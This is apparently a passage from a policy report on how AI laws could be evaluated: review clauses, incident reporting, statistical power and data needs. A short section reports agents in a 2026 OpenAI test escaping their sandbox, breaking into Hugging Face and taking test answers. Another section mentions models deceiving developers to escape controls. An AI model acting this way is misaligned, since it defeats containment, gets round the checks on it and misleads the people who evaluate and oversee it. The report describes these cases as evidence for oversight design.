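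The gap could provide some of that evidence. If services stopped scanning in April, researchers could compare the number of reports those services made to the authorities before, during and after the lapse. They would also need to find out what the reports led to. Suppose reports fell from 1,000 to 400. The loss would be far more serious if most of the missing 600 would have led police to an abused child than if most would have concerned lawful family photographs. The next deadline is less than two years away, so the services and police would have to start matching reports to outcomes soon.

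### State sunset reviews

The federal and European laws above reached their deadlines one at a time. In the 1970s, many US states tried to make expiry reviews routine by setting expiry dates for whole groups of agencies and reviewing each agency before its date. Colorado passed one of the first such laws in 1976, and about half the states followed. The states mainly wanted to close agencies and licensing boards that no longer served a purpose, though some laws also covered regulations.

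Sunset reviews seem to have rarely closed agencies outright, at least in Texas, which has one of the longest-running programmes. By the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's own count, legislators have abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged about 50 more into others. The commission covers roughly 130 agencies and reviews most of them about every 12 years, which implies fewer than one abolition for every ten reviews. Some of those agencies might have closed without the programme. Guido Calabresi, a judge and scholar whose criticism Gersen quotes, guessed in 1982 that the states had abolished only trivial regulations that they would have repealed anyway.

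Reviews can be useful even when they close few agencies. An agency may simplify its rules or drop a useless licence because it expects a review, and a legislature can order changes as a condition of renewal. But legislators may also use reviews for purposes other than efficiency. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes them as a bargaining tool that helps legislatures limit the executive's influence over state boards.

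The costs are poorly documented. Gersen describes significant work for the agencies preparing for review and the committees reviewing them, but gives no dollar figure. Several states later repealed their laws or replaced them with lighter audits. To judge whether a programme was worth its cost, an evaluator would need to know the savings and the hours spent on every review, including those that changed nothing.

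The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises recent research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt using about 60 years of state data. On average, they associate adopting a sunset law with a 27% rise in real GDP per person, or about $9,000, within ten years.

The estimated rise in incomes is more than a typical decade of US growth, and far more than closing some minor boards could plausibly produce. States that adopted sunset laws may have grown faster for other reasons, such as migration or rising energy prices. According to the summary, the average effect became meaningfully smaller when the researchers excluded poorly matched states, and some groups of states showed smaller or even negative effects. The summary does not report how many agencies closed or what the reviews cost, so readers cannot trace how the reviews would have raised incomes.

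The study's findings on timing are more believable. The gains tapered off about five years after adoption. Quandt suggests that early reviews cleared a backlog of agencies that did little, and the remaining agencies then learned how to survive. Quandt recommends making the threat of expiry more credible by requiring a vote for every renewal and banning automatic extensions. The federal cases suggest that a credible threat may not be enough to force a decision. The cyber information-sharing law expired twice, and Congress still put off the decision.

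## Review and expiry clauses in existing AI laws

Most AI laws have review clauses but no expiry dates, so a critical report won't end a law by itself. Utah's law, which has an expiry date, is an exception. The most informative evaluations of an AI law so far are of New York City's rules on hiring software, which have neither a review clause nor an expiry date.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to report to Parliament and the Council on a fixed timetable.

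| Deadline | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether to add new high-risk areas or transparency duties, how well supervision works, and whether the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, has enough power and staff |
| 2 August 2029 | The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency |
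| 2 August 2031 | How authorities have enforced the Act |

The 2029 report and most of the 2028 reviews recur every four years. The yearly check continues as long as the Commission itself has the power to update the high-risk list. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

No report changes the law directly. If the Commission finds a dangerous use during a yearly check, it can add that use to the high-risk list, provided it falls within one of the eight areas the list already covers. The addition takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. To add a new ban, both institutions have to pass an ordinary amendment. After the broader reports, the Commission has to propose changes only if it thinks they are appropriate.

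Article 112 is more specific than many of the clauses that EU auditors criticised in 2018, but its specific requirements mainly concern administration. The 2028 report on high-risk areas and supervision must cover the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the technical standards available and the number of companies entering the market. An authority could have plenty of staff and impose many fines while hiring software remained as biased as before. The number of new companies is closer to an outcome, but the article covers only those that enter after the Act applies, so without an earlier count nobody could tell whether the Act had deterred any.

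The Commission must consider AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, and member states have to supply information when it asks. But Article 112 doesn't require anyone to start measuring those effects.

### Postponed duties and unchanged review dates

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This regulation is separate from the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. It changes Articles 111 and 113 of the Act but not Article 112, and a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) confirms that the review dates there are unchanged.

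The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay leaves the reviewers with much less experience to draw on.

| Review due | Months of duties for listed uses: original plan | Now | Months of duties for products: original plan | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
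| August 2028 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| August 2029 | 36 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| August 2031 | 60 | 44 | 48 | 36 |

These figures are upper limits, because the Commission has to collect evidence and write each report before the deadline. Its guidance recommends at least three full years of data. Only the 2031 assessment could meet that standard, and for products, collecting three years of data would leave no time for analysis.

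Many systems will also stay outside the rules for years. If a company sells a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An evaluator in 2029 could therefore find hospitals and employers using a mixture of covered and exempt software. Comparing the two groups could mislead, since companies may rush their weakest products to market before the deadline.

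Other parts of the Act will have a longer record. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because only some of the duties were delayed. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although enforcement of both began only in August 2026. By August 2028 the Commission could report on two years of enforcing these rules.

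There were good reasons for the postponement. The EU explains in the new regulation that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive. Evidence from companies trying to comply without standards might also have been a poor guide to how the rules normally work. It is harder to see why legislators left the review dates unchanged. An early report could still be useful if it looks for administrative problems, as the GDPR reports did with cross-border cases, but it can't show whether high-risk systems became safer.

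The Omnibus may also make the eventual evidence harder to combine. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how their products perform after sale. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for their monitoring plans, but now it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives companies flexibility but makes them more likely to track errors in ways an evaluator can't compare, as happened under the EU's temporary rule on scanning messages.

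### The first yearly check

The European Commission has published one of the yearly checks. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. According to the report, the next assessment is due in 2026.

The Commission used three kinds of evidence, including consultations with member states and the public. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of bans or the high-risk list, largely because it was too early to judge. Of the 547 responses to the public consultation, just over 10% proposed new bans and about 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted people who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so the remaining 80% to 90% don't show how many respondents supported them.

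The third source was an OECD database of AI incidents, which held 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission sorted them by whether the Act already dealt with the problem. Almost half fell outside the Act or came under other EU laws, such as copyright law. About 30% deserved a closer look. Roughly two-thirds of these resembled banned practices, and the rest involved areas on the high-risk list.

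Using incident data was a sensible way to look for gaps in the law, but the data can't show how common each kind of harm is. The database's entries are short and come mostly from news coverage around the world, so a celebrity deepfake is far more likely to appear than a benefits claim that software wrongly refused. The European Commission acknowledges these limits and describes most of its results in terms such as "a considerable number". The data also ends a year before the report's date, less than four months after the first bans began to apply.

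The check found one clear gap. The Act's ban on AI systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour didn't cover software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, because such software doesn't manipulate its victims. The Commission also listed several other uses to monitor, including mental-health chatbots, AI companions, debt collection and political deepfakes.

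Legislators closed the gap within weeks through the Omnibus, which added bans on both kinds of image generator from 2 December 2026. The report probably had little influence on this, because Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, less than four weeks after the report, which left very little time to draft a detailed ban from scratch. The new regulation mentions the duty to keep the list under review, but its stated reason for acting is the widespread use of such software.

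### California and New York

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger, they have only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Large developers that break the law risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

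The law also requires three state bodies to report each year, starting in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of reports from whistleblowers. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", which currently means a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definitions stay the same unless the legislature changes them.

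Advice on definitions is useful because a fixed computing threshold could soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. But none of these reports has to cover whether the law improved safety. The incident summaries may also contain very little, because California has only a few developers of this size, and officials who want to keep them anonymous will have to leave out details that would help outsiders understand what went wrong.

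The definition of an incident narrows the record further. Gomez and colleagues, in a study reviewed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), compared SB 53's incident rules with the EU's. They said the rules lack a duty to report near misses and a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. This is slightly too harsh on SB 53, which covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, even if nobody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues also found that SB 53's main categories of harm have no direct counterpart in EU law, so evaluators couldn't simply add the two sets of incidents together.

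New York's RAISE Act covers similar developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers and publish yearly reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California and New York can't easily serve as comparison groups for each other, because the same developers sell the same models in both. Evaluators might still learn something about reporting from New York's shorter deadline, for example if developers send early notices there that they later decide not to file in California.

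### Utah's expiry date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024. It requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI, and it set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Act was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027 before it had been in force for a year. They narrowed the disclosure duties in the same session. By then they had some idea of how businesses saw the rules, but hardly any evidence of how the rules had affected customers.

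Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must report to a legislative committee by 30 November each year on its "learning laboratory", which studies particular uses of AI and can recommend new laws. The office can also give a company temporary relief from some state rules while the company tests a product. The laboratory first studied mental health, and in 2025 Utah passed a law on mental-health chatbots. This is a more direct link between study and legislation than most review clauses have produced.

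The experiments are limited as evidence because companies volunteer for them, and those that expect good results are the most likely to apply. The office's report also covers the laboratory, so legislators could know a lot about chatbots by the expiry date and still not know whether the disclosure duties helped anyone. They will probably have to decide by early March 2027, when their regular session ends.

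### South Korea and other countries

South Korea's AI framework act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety and transparency duties and has no expiry date. Its closest equivalent to a regular review is a national AI plan, which the science minister must draw up every three years. The plan could include an assessment of the law, but its main purpose is to set future policy, much of it on industry growth. The government promised not to fine companies for at least the first year, so evidence from 2026 will be of little use for judging how they behave under enforcement.

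Many countries do not yet have much binding AI law to evaluate. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. The sample included the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four areas studied: assessing serious risks, testing models, banning dangerous practices and reporting incidents. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU placed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

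Voluntary rules can change behaviour, but their effects are hard to study because a company that ignores them has no reason to keep records or explain itself. Schwab and colleagues also found that almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on the results. Their survey did not cover review clauses, so it does not show how many of these jurisdictions plan to review their own rules.

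The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in the US Congress are not yet law, so legislators can still decide what a review of them would have to measure. When Congress passed FOSTA, it asked GAO to count lawsuits and restitution orders, and it learned almost nothing about trafficking.

### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has a longer record than any of the state laws on frontier models. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which score or rank job applicants and employees. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer may not use such a tool unless someone has audited it for bias and the employer has given the required notices.

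An independent auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool if it publishes the result, although it may then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

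The law works only if employers publish their audits and people respond to the results. Applicants could avoid employers with poor audits, lawyers could sue, and employers could replace bad tools to avoid embarrassment.

### Why a missing notice proves so little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quoted the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless".

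The figures don't show that 373 employers broke the law. An employer has nothing to publish if it uses no automated tool or if its tool falls outside the legal definition, which employers largely decide for themselves. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that generally means the tool's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other, or can overrule a human decision. A company whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can conclude that it is exempt, and an outsider has no way to check. Employers can also notify applicants by post or email, and a search of websites would miss those notices.

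*Null Compliance* is named after this problem, in which the absence of a notice could mean either a breach or an exemption. The share of employers that publish an audit is the product of two unknown numbers:

share publishing = share covered by the law × share of covered employers that comply

Here, 18 of the 391 employers, or 4.6%, were found to be complying. If the law covered only 5% of the 391, 92% of those covered were complying. If it covered half, only about 9% were. The first case would suggest that the law is too narrow, and the second that the city isn't enforcing it, and these problems need different remedies. Requiring a statement from every employer, including those that consider themselves exempt, would help to distinguish between them.

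Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools are fair, or that employers improved them before publishing, which would be a success for the law. But an employer with a bad result can also stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it, and its audit would then never appear. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studies the published audits, but these come only from employers that chose to publish, so they can't represent all hiring tools in the city.

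### What the state comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, had access that the students lacked. The comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In their December 2025 report, the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

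A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, summarises the most useful test, in which state auditors examined the same 32 companies that the city had reviewed. The city had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17. Since both examined the same employers, differences between companies can't explain the gap. The city evidently missed many possible violations, although an auditor's suspicion is not a legal finding, and 32 companies are too few to estimate the citywide rate of violations.

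The city had received only two complaints about the law in two years, but this is weak evidence that employers were complying. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff directed only three to the right place. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, and the city had trouble detecting violations when employers disclosed nothing. Enforcement that relies on complaints will tend to miss the employers who hide the most.

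City officials accepted most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. The comptroller has since found a related weakness in the city's oversight of its own AI use, because the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesman responded that the latest yearly report listed a record number of tools (City & State, 2026). The record number could reflect better reporting, wider use of AI, or both.

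The two studies of Local Law 144, neither of which the law required, show fairly clearly where it fails. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them, and the city rarely checked their decisions. Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer, which would require selection rates from before July 2023 that employers had no duty to publish. The comptroller needed only two years of records to show that enforcement was weak, but a study of discrimination would probably have needed more time and far better data.

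### Colorado's missing evidence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more ambitious than the New York City law. It would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They would have had to assess their systems every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. Those assessments and reports could have given evaluators a useful record.

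No such record exists because the state repealed the Act in May 2026, before it applied. Researchers could still ask companies what they spent preparing, and some companies may have improved their software in advance. But the repeal is not evidence that the law failed, and supporters can't point to any benefits. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, which leaves very little time to record conditions beforehand.

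### The clauses compared

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | When | What the report covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, to Parliament and the Council | Yearly; broader reviews in 2028, 2029 and 2031 | Banned and high-risk lists, supervision, then the whole Act | The Commission may update the high-risk list or propose amendments |
| California SB 53 | State agencies, mainly to the legislature | Yearly from January 2027 | Incidents, whistleblower reports and definitions | The legislature decides; no expiry |
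| New York RAISE Act | New oversight office, to the public | Yearly, after the law applies in January 2027 | Large AI developers | The legislature decides; no expiry |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, to a legislative committee | Yearly, by 30 November | The learning laboratory and proposed laws | The Act expires in July 2027 unless renewed |
| South Korea's framework act | Science minister, through a national plan | Every three years | AI policy and industry | The plan guides future policy; no expiry |
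| New York City Local Law 144 | No one | No date | Nothing required; outsiders studied compliance and enforcement | The city accepted most of the audit's advice; no expiry |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Companies, to the attorney general, if they found discrimination | Never applied | No reports under the Act | Repealed and replaced in May 2026 |

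## What must be measured for an AI law to be evaluated

Most review clauses in AI laws specify who must report and by when. To find out whether a law worked, an evaluator also needs a baseline, later measurements to compare with it, and a comparison group. How much of this an evaluator can get depends on the duties the law imposes, and the table covers three common kinds.

| | Transparency | Anti-discrimination testing | Prevention of severe harm |
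|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Give officials evidence about AI risks | Fairer decisions, for example in hiring | Fewer disasters caused by AI |
| Output | Safety plans and incident reports | Published bias audits | Risk assessments and safeguards |
| Outcome | Officials learn of serious problems earlier and act on them | Similar applicants have similar chances, whatever their sex or race | Fewer deaths and large losses |
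| Baseline | How officials learned of past problems; partly recoverable from records | Earlier selection rates; employers may still hold them | Earlier disasters; too few to give a rate |
| Comparison group | Weak: developers too small for the law to cover | Usable: employers in other cities | None: the law covers nearly all the developers that matter |

According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, California's SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. An evaluator could list the serious AI problems from the years before and after the law and find out how California officials first heard of each one. If officials still learn of most problems from the news after the law takes effect, the law is adding little. Officials in other states are a poor comparison group because they can read the same published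 safety plans.

Lawmakers may also hope that disclosure will make companies behave better, which is easier to test if someone already counts the harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research on US mines, where fewer workers were hurt once the law made operators report their safety records to investors. The researchers could study this outcome because US regulators already collected figures on mine injuries, but no comparable figures exist for most AI harms.

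Anti-discrimination testing offers the best prospects for evaluation, because hiring decisions are common and employers keep records of them. Researchers can also measure discrimination without employers' help by sending pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If they start before a law applies, they have a baseline. Employers in other cities can serve as the comparison group, although a national company that fixes its software everywhere would affect hiring in those cities too.

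Laws against severe harm are the hardest to evaluate because even perfect records would contain very few cases of it. For example, California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which a State Assembly analysis describes as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### Why reports can rise while harm falls

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, identify three things that are mixed together in a count of incident reports:

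reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

A law could halve the number of incidents while persuading more companies to report them.

| Invented figures | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Share reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 30 |

If an AI law cut incidents from 100 to 50 while the share that companies reported rose from 20% to 60%, reports would rise by 50%, from 20 to 30, even though the law had prevented half the harm. This problem made counts of data breaches hard to interpret. Reports can also fall while harm increases. If companies lose interest in reporting and the share reported drops from 60% to 20%, incidents could double from 50 to 100 while reports fell from 30 to 20.

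An evaluator can correct a count of reported incidents by estimating the share of incidents that are reported. Inspectors could visit a random sample of hospitals, search their records for AI incidents and check how many the hospitals had reported. If they found 40 incidents and the hospitals had reported eight of them, the share would be 20%, and a total count of 20 reports would imply about 100 incidents. The inspectors would have to repeat the exercise after the law began to apply, because the share is likely to change.

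Inspectors would still miss incidents that left no trace in the records, and companies themselves often fail to notice problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### How long an evaluator would have to wait

Even if companies reported every incident, the count would vary by chance. A state that averages five serious incidents a year might have two in one year and eight in the next with no change in safety. The evaluator therefore needs enough incidents to tell a real fall from chance variation.

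Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two periods of equal length, the number of incidents needed in the earlier period is approximately:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [2 × (1 − √r)²]

Here r is the new incident rate divided by the old one, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk (in a two-sided test) and 0.84 to the 80% chance. If the law halves the rate, r is 0.5 and N is 7.84 / 0.172, or about 46, and the evaluator would expect 23 incidents in the later period. At five incidents a year, the 46 incidents in the earlier period take about nine years to collect, and the later period has to be just as long. For a law that applied from the start of 2027, the evaluator would have an answer in 2036 but would need records going back to 2018, and the AI systems of that year would be a very poor baseline for those of the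 2030s.

The formula assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant average rate within each period. AI incidents may well break this assumption, because one faulty update can cause the same failure in many places at once. If clustering makes the variance of the count twice its average, the evaluator needs twice as many incidents, and therefore eighteen years on each side.

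Nine years is also optimistic because it is based on a simple before-and-after comparison. Adding a comparison group of the same size would rule out some other explanations for a fall in incidents, but the group's count fluctuates too, which roughly doubles the number of incidents needed.

The wait depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a 90% cut in incidents would take only about eight in the earlier period, or less than two years' worth, although the formula is rough at such small numbers. Detecting a 20% cut would take about 350, or 70 years' worth. The wait depends just as much on how common the harm is. With 1,000 incidents a year, 46 would occur in under three weeks, and chance would no longer be the main difficulty. Ten similar states that adopted similar laws and pooled their records would need about a year of data from before the laws and a year from after, provided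 they all counted the same things.

Several years without a disaster are weak evidence that an AI law has succeeded. If disasters happen at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. After three years without a disaster, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below about one a year. After ten years, the limit is still about one disaster every three years.

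If a disaster would happen on average once in 50 years without any law, there is a 94% chance that none would happen in a given three years. To show with the same confidence that such disasters now happen less than once a century, the evaluator would need 300 years without one.

### Measuring safety without disasters

Evaluations of laws against rare disasters must therefore rely largely on intermediate measures, which record conditions that make a disaster more or less likely. In safeguard tests, for example, testers try to make a model help with something forbidden, such as designing a weapon, and record how often they succeed. They can make thousands of attempts, so they can quickly detect a small improvement in the safeguards. Evaluators can also count near misses and use audit findings on whether a company's controls work.

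According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle, and the Basel II banking framework treats them as information for managing risk. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

An event in July 2026 shows what such a system could record. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off and no intended access to the internet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how AI agents built on two of the models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited, but the event showed that the test environment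 could not contain the agents, which an evaluator of a law against severe harm would want to know. With a complete record of such escapes, an evaluator could see whether they were becoming less common.

All these measures become less reliable once companies have a reason to improve their scores. Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 attack prompts, and the share that gets past a model's safeguards falls from 10% to 1% in a year. If the company trained the model to refuse those particular prompts, the share of new attacks that succeed may have fallen only from 10% to 8%, and the regulator's measure would overstate the improvement in safety.

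Companies can also influence a score by how they run the test. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that even changing the spacing of a prompt can cause large shifts in a model's performance. They note that the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to follow standardised evaluation protocols but gives little guidance on what an evaluation should include. An evaluator who receives scores from five companies may therefore have results from five different tests. Tests also become less useful as models improve, because if every model blocks 99% of attacks, the test can no longer show which models are safer.

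The number of recorded near misses can fall because staff stop recording them, which is a good argument for aviation's no-blame principle. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment uncovers, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. In California, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A summary that reports no new risks could mean that the developer is safe or that it did not look hard for risks.

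An audit is limited by what the auditors may examine. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's related safeguards were. Their report could describe what the agents did, but an evaluator could not use it to judge OpenAI's safety practices.

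Written warnings to investors have already lost some of their value in this way. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that US companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. The link weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, issued guidance in 2011. Companies had begun to include the warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, which may partly reflect the same habit.

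Evaluators can limit these distortions by keeping some tests secret, replacing them often and having someone outside the company run them. They can also check intermediate measures against harms that are common enough to count. For example, if models that do well on safeguard tests are involved in fewer cases of fraud, the tests probably measure something real. A test that failed to predict fraud would deserve little trust, but one that succeeded might still not predict disasters, which may have different causes.

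### The data an evaluator needs

The most basic requirement is a fixed definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues find that official definitions mostly cover harm that has already happened, while some public databases also include harm that nearly happened. They also ask how to count a recurring failure. If one hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 people, that could count as one incident or 5,000. Either rule can work, but changing the rule in the year a law takes effect would ruin the comparison of incident counts before and after the law.

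California's definitions are likely to change. OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53, and in November 2026 the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators broaden the definition of an incident, the state should also keep counting under the old one for a few years. Otherwise no one could tell how much of any rise in the count comes from the new wording.

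The evaluator needs accurate dates to decide whether each incident happened before or after the law applied. The European Commission's draft reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the "end date" could be the day a company fixed its system or the day the harm stopped. Public databases often lack a start date. Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the date under which a database listed the incident for 865 of the 1,901 incidents they analysed most closely. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days in reports about self-driving cars, so a database could easily list an incident as happening after a law applied when it actually happened before.

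Evaluators also need usage counts, because harm can rise simply because more people use a product. Suppose incidents fall from 100 to 50 while use doubles from 10 million tasks to 20 million. The count has halved, but the rate has fallen by three-quarters, from 10 per million tasks to 2.5. Suitable measures of use would be applicants screened by a hiring tool, scans read by medical software and tasks attempted by an AI agent. Companies generally have these figures but have a commercial reason to keep them private.

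To track a trend, an evaluator should measure the same group of hospitals, employers or developers every year and record why any of them leave. If the group grows, the number of incidents will rise even when safety doesn't change. A law could name the group before its rules take effect and require members to report under both the old rules and the new ones. Regulators would need to add new companies separately, because the leading developers may change from year to year.

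Researchers need individual records, because yearly totals don't show whether the mix of products or users has changed. These records can contain trade secrets and private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after companies had disguised or aggregated it. Statistics agencies manage similar risks by letting vetted researchers analyse tax and health records on secure computers and checking the results before release. AI regulators could do the same while publishing counts of incidents by type.

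Under SB 53, the yearly report on incidents must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. These omissions are sensible in a public document, but the legislature receives the same report. Legislators could lack the details they need to judge whether the law is working.

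### Incident databases

The largest public collections come from sources other than government regulators. They are useful for discovering what can go wrong but are weak measures of how often it does.

| Source | What counts | Where the records come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | A community of contributors |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | Clusters of news articles |
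| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies | Public sources, chosen by editors |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | The same records, with added labels for cause, type of risk and severity |

The descriptions of what each source counts come from *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which compares the four, and from the database's own definition. The MIT tracker adds no incidents to those in the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably overlap too, because both rely heavily on news coverage.

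According to that framework, a database is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most types of AI harm, because people report so few of them. A lower bound helps a legislator who wants to know whether a harm exists, but an evaluator needs to know how far it is below the true number and whether that gap is changing. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three of the collections into 9,001 incidents recorded since 2016, and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them.

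Schwab and colleagues cite figures showing that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The 55% increase could reflect more dangerous systems, more use or more reporting. The database also publishes a leaderboard of contributors to encourage submissions, so recruiting more volunteers could itself raise the count.

California's rules on self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare the AI Incident Database with mandatory reports. Companies testing these cars must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with incidents in the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.123, and it was not statistically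 significant even after allowing for late news coverage.

The researchers then used each source to classify every month into one of six phases, such as rare occurrence or rapid expansion. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% that would match by chance. Some disagreement is expected because companies report minor bumps that no journalist would cover. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the database would have missed most of the changes in the official figures.

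Checking whether the cars had become safer also required mileage data. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the incidents reflect increased use rather than increased danger. The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

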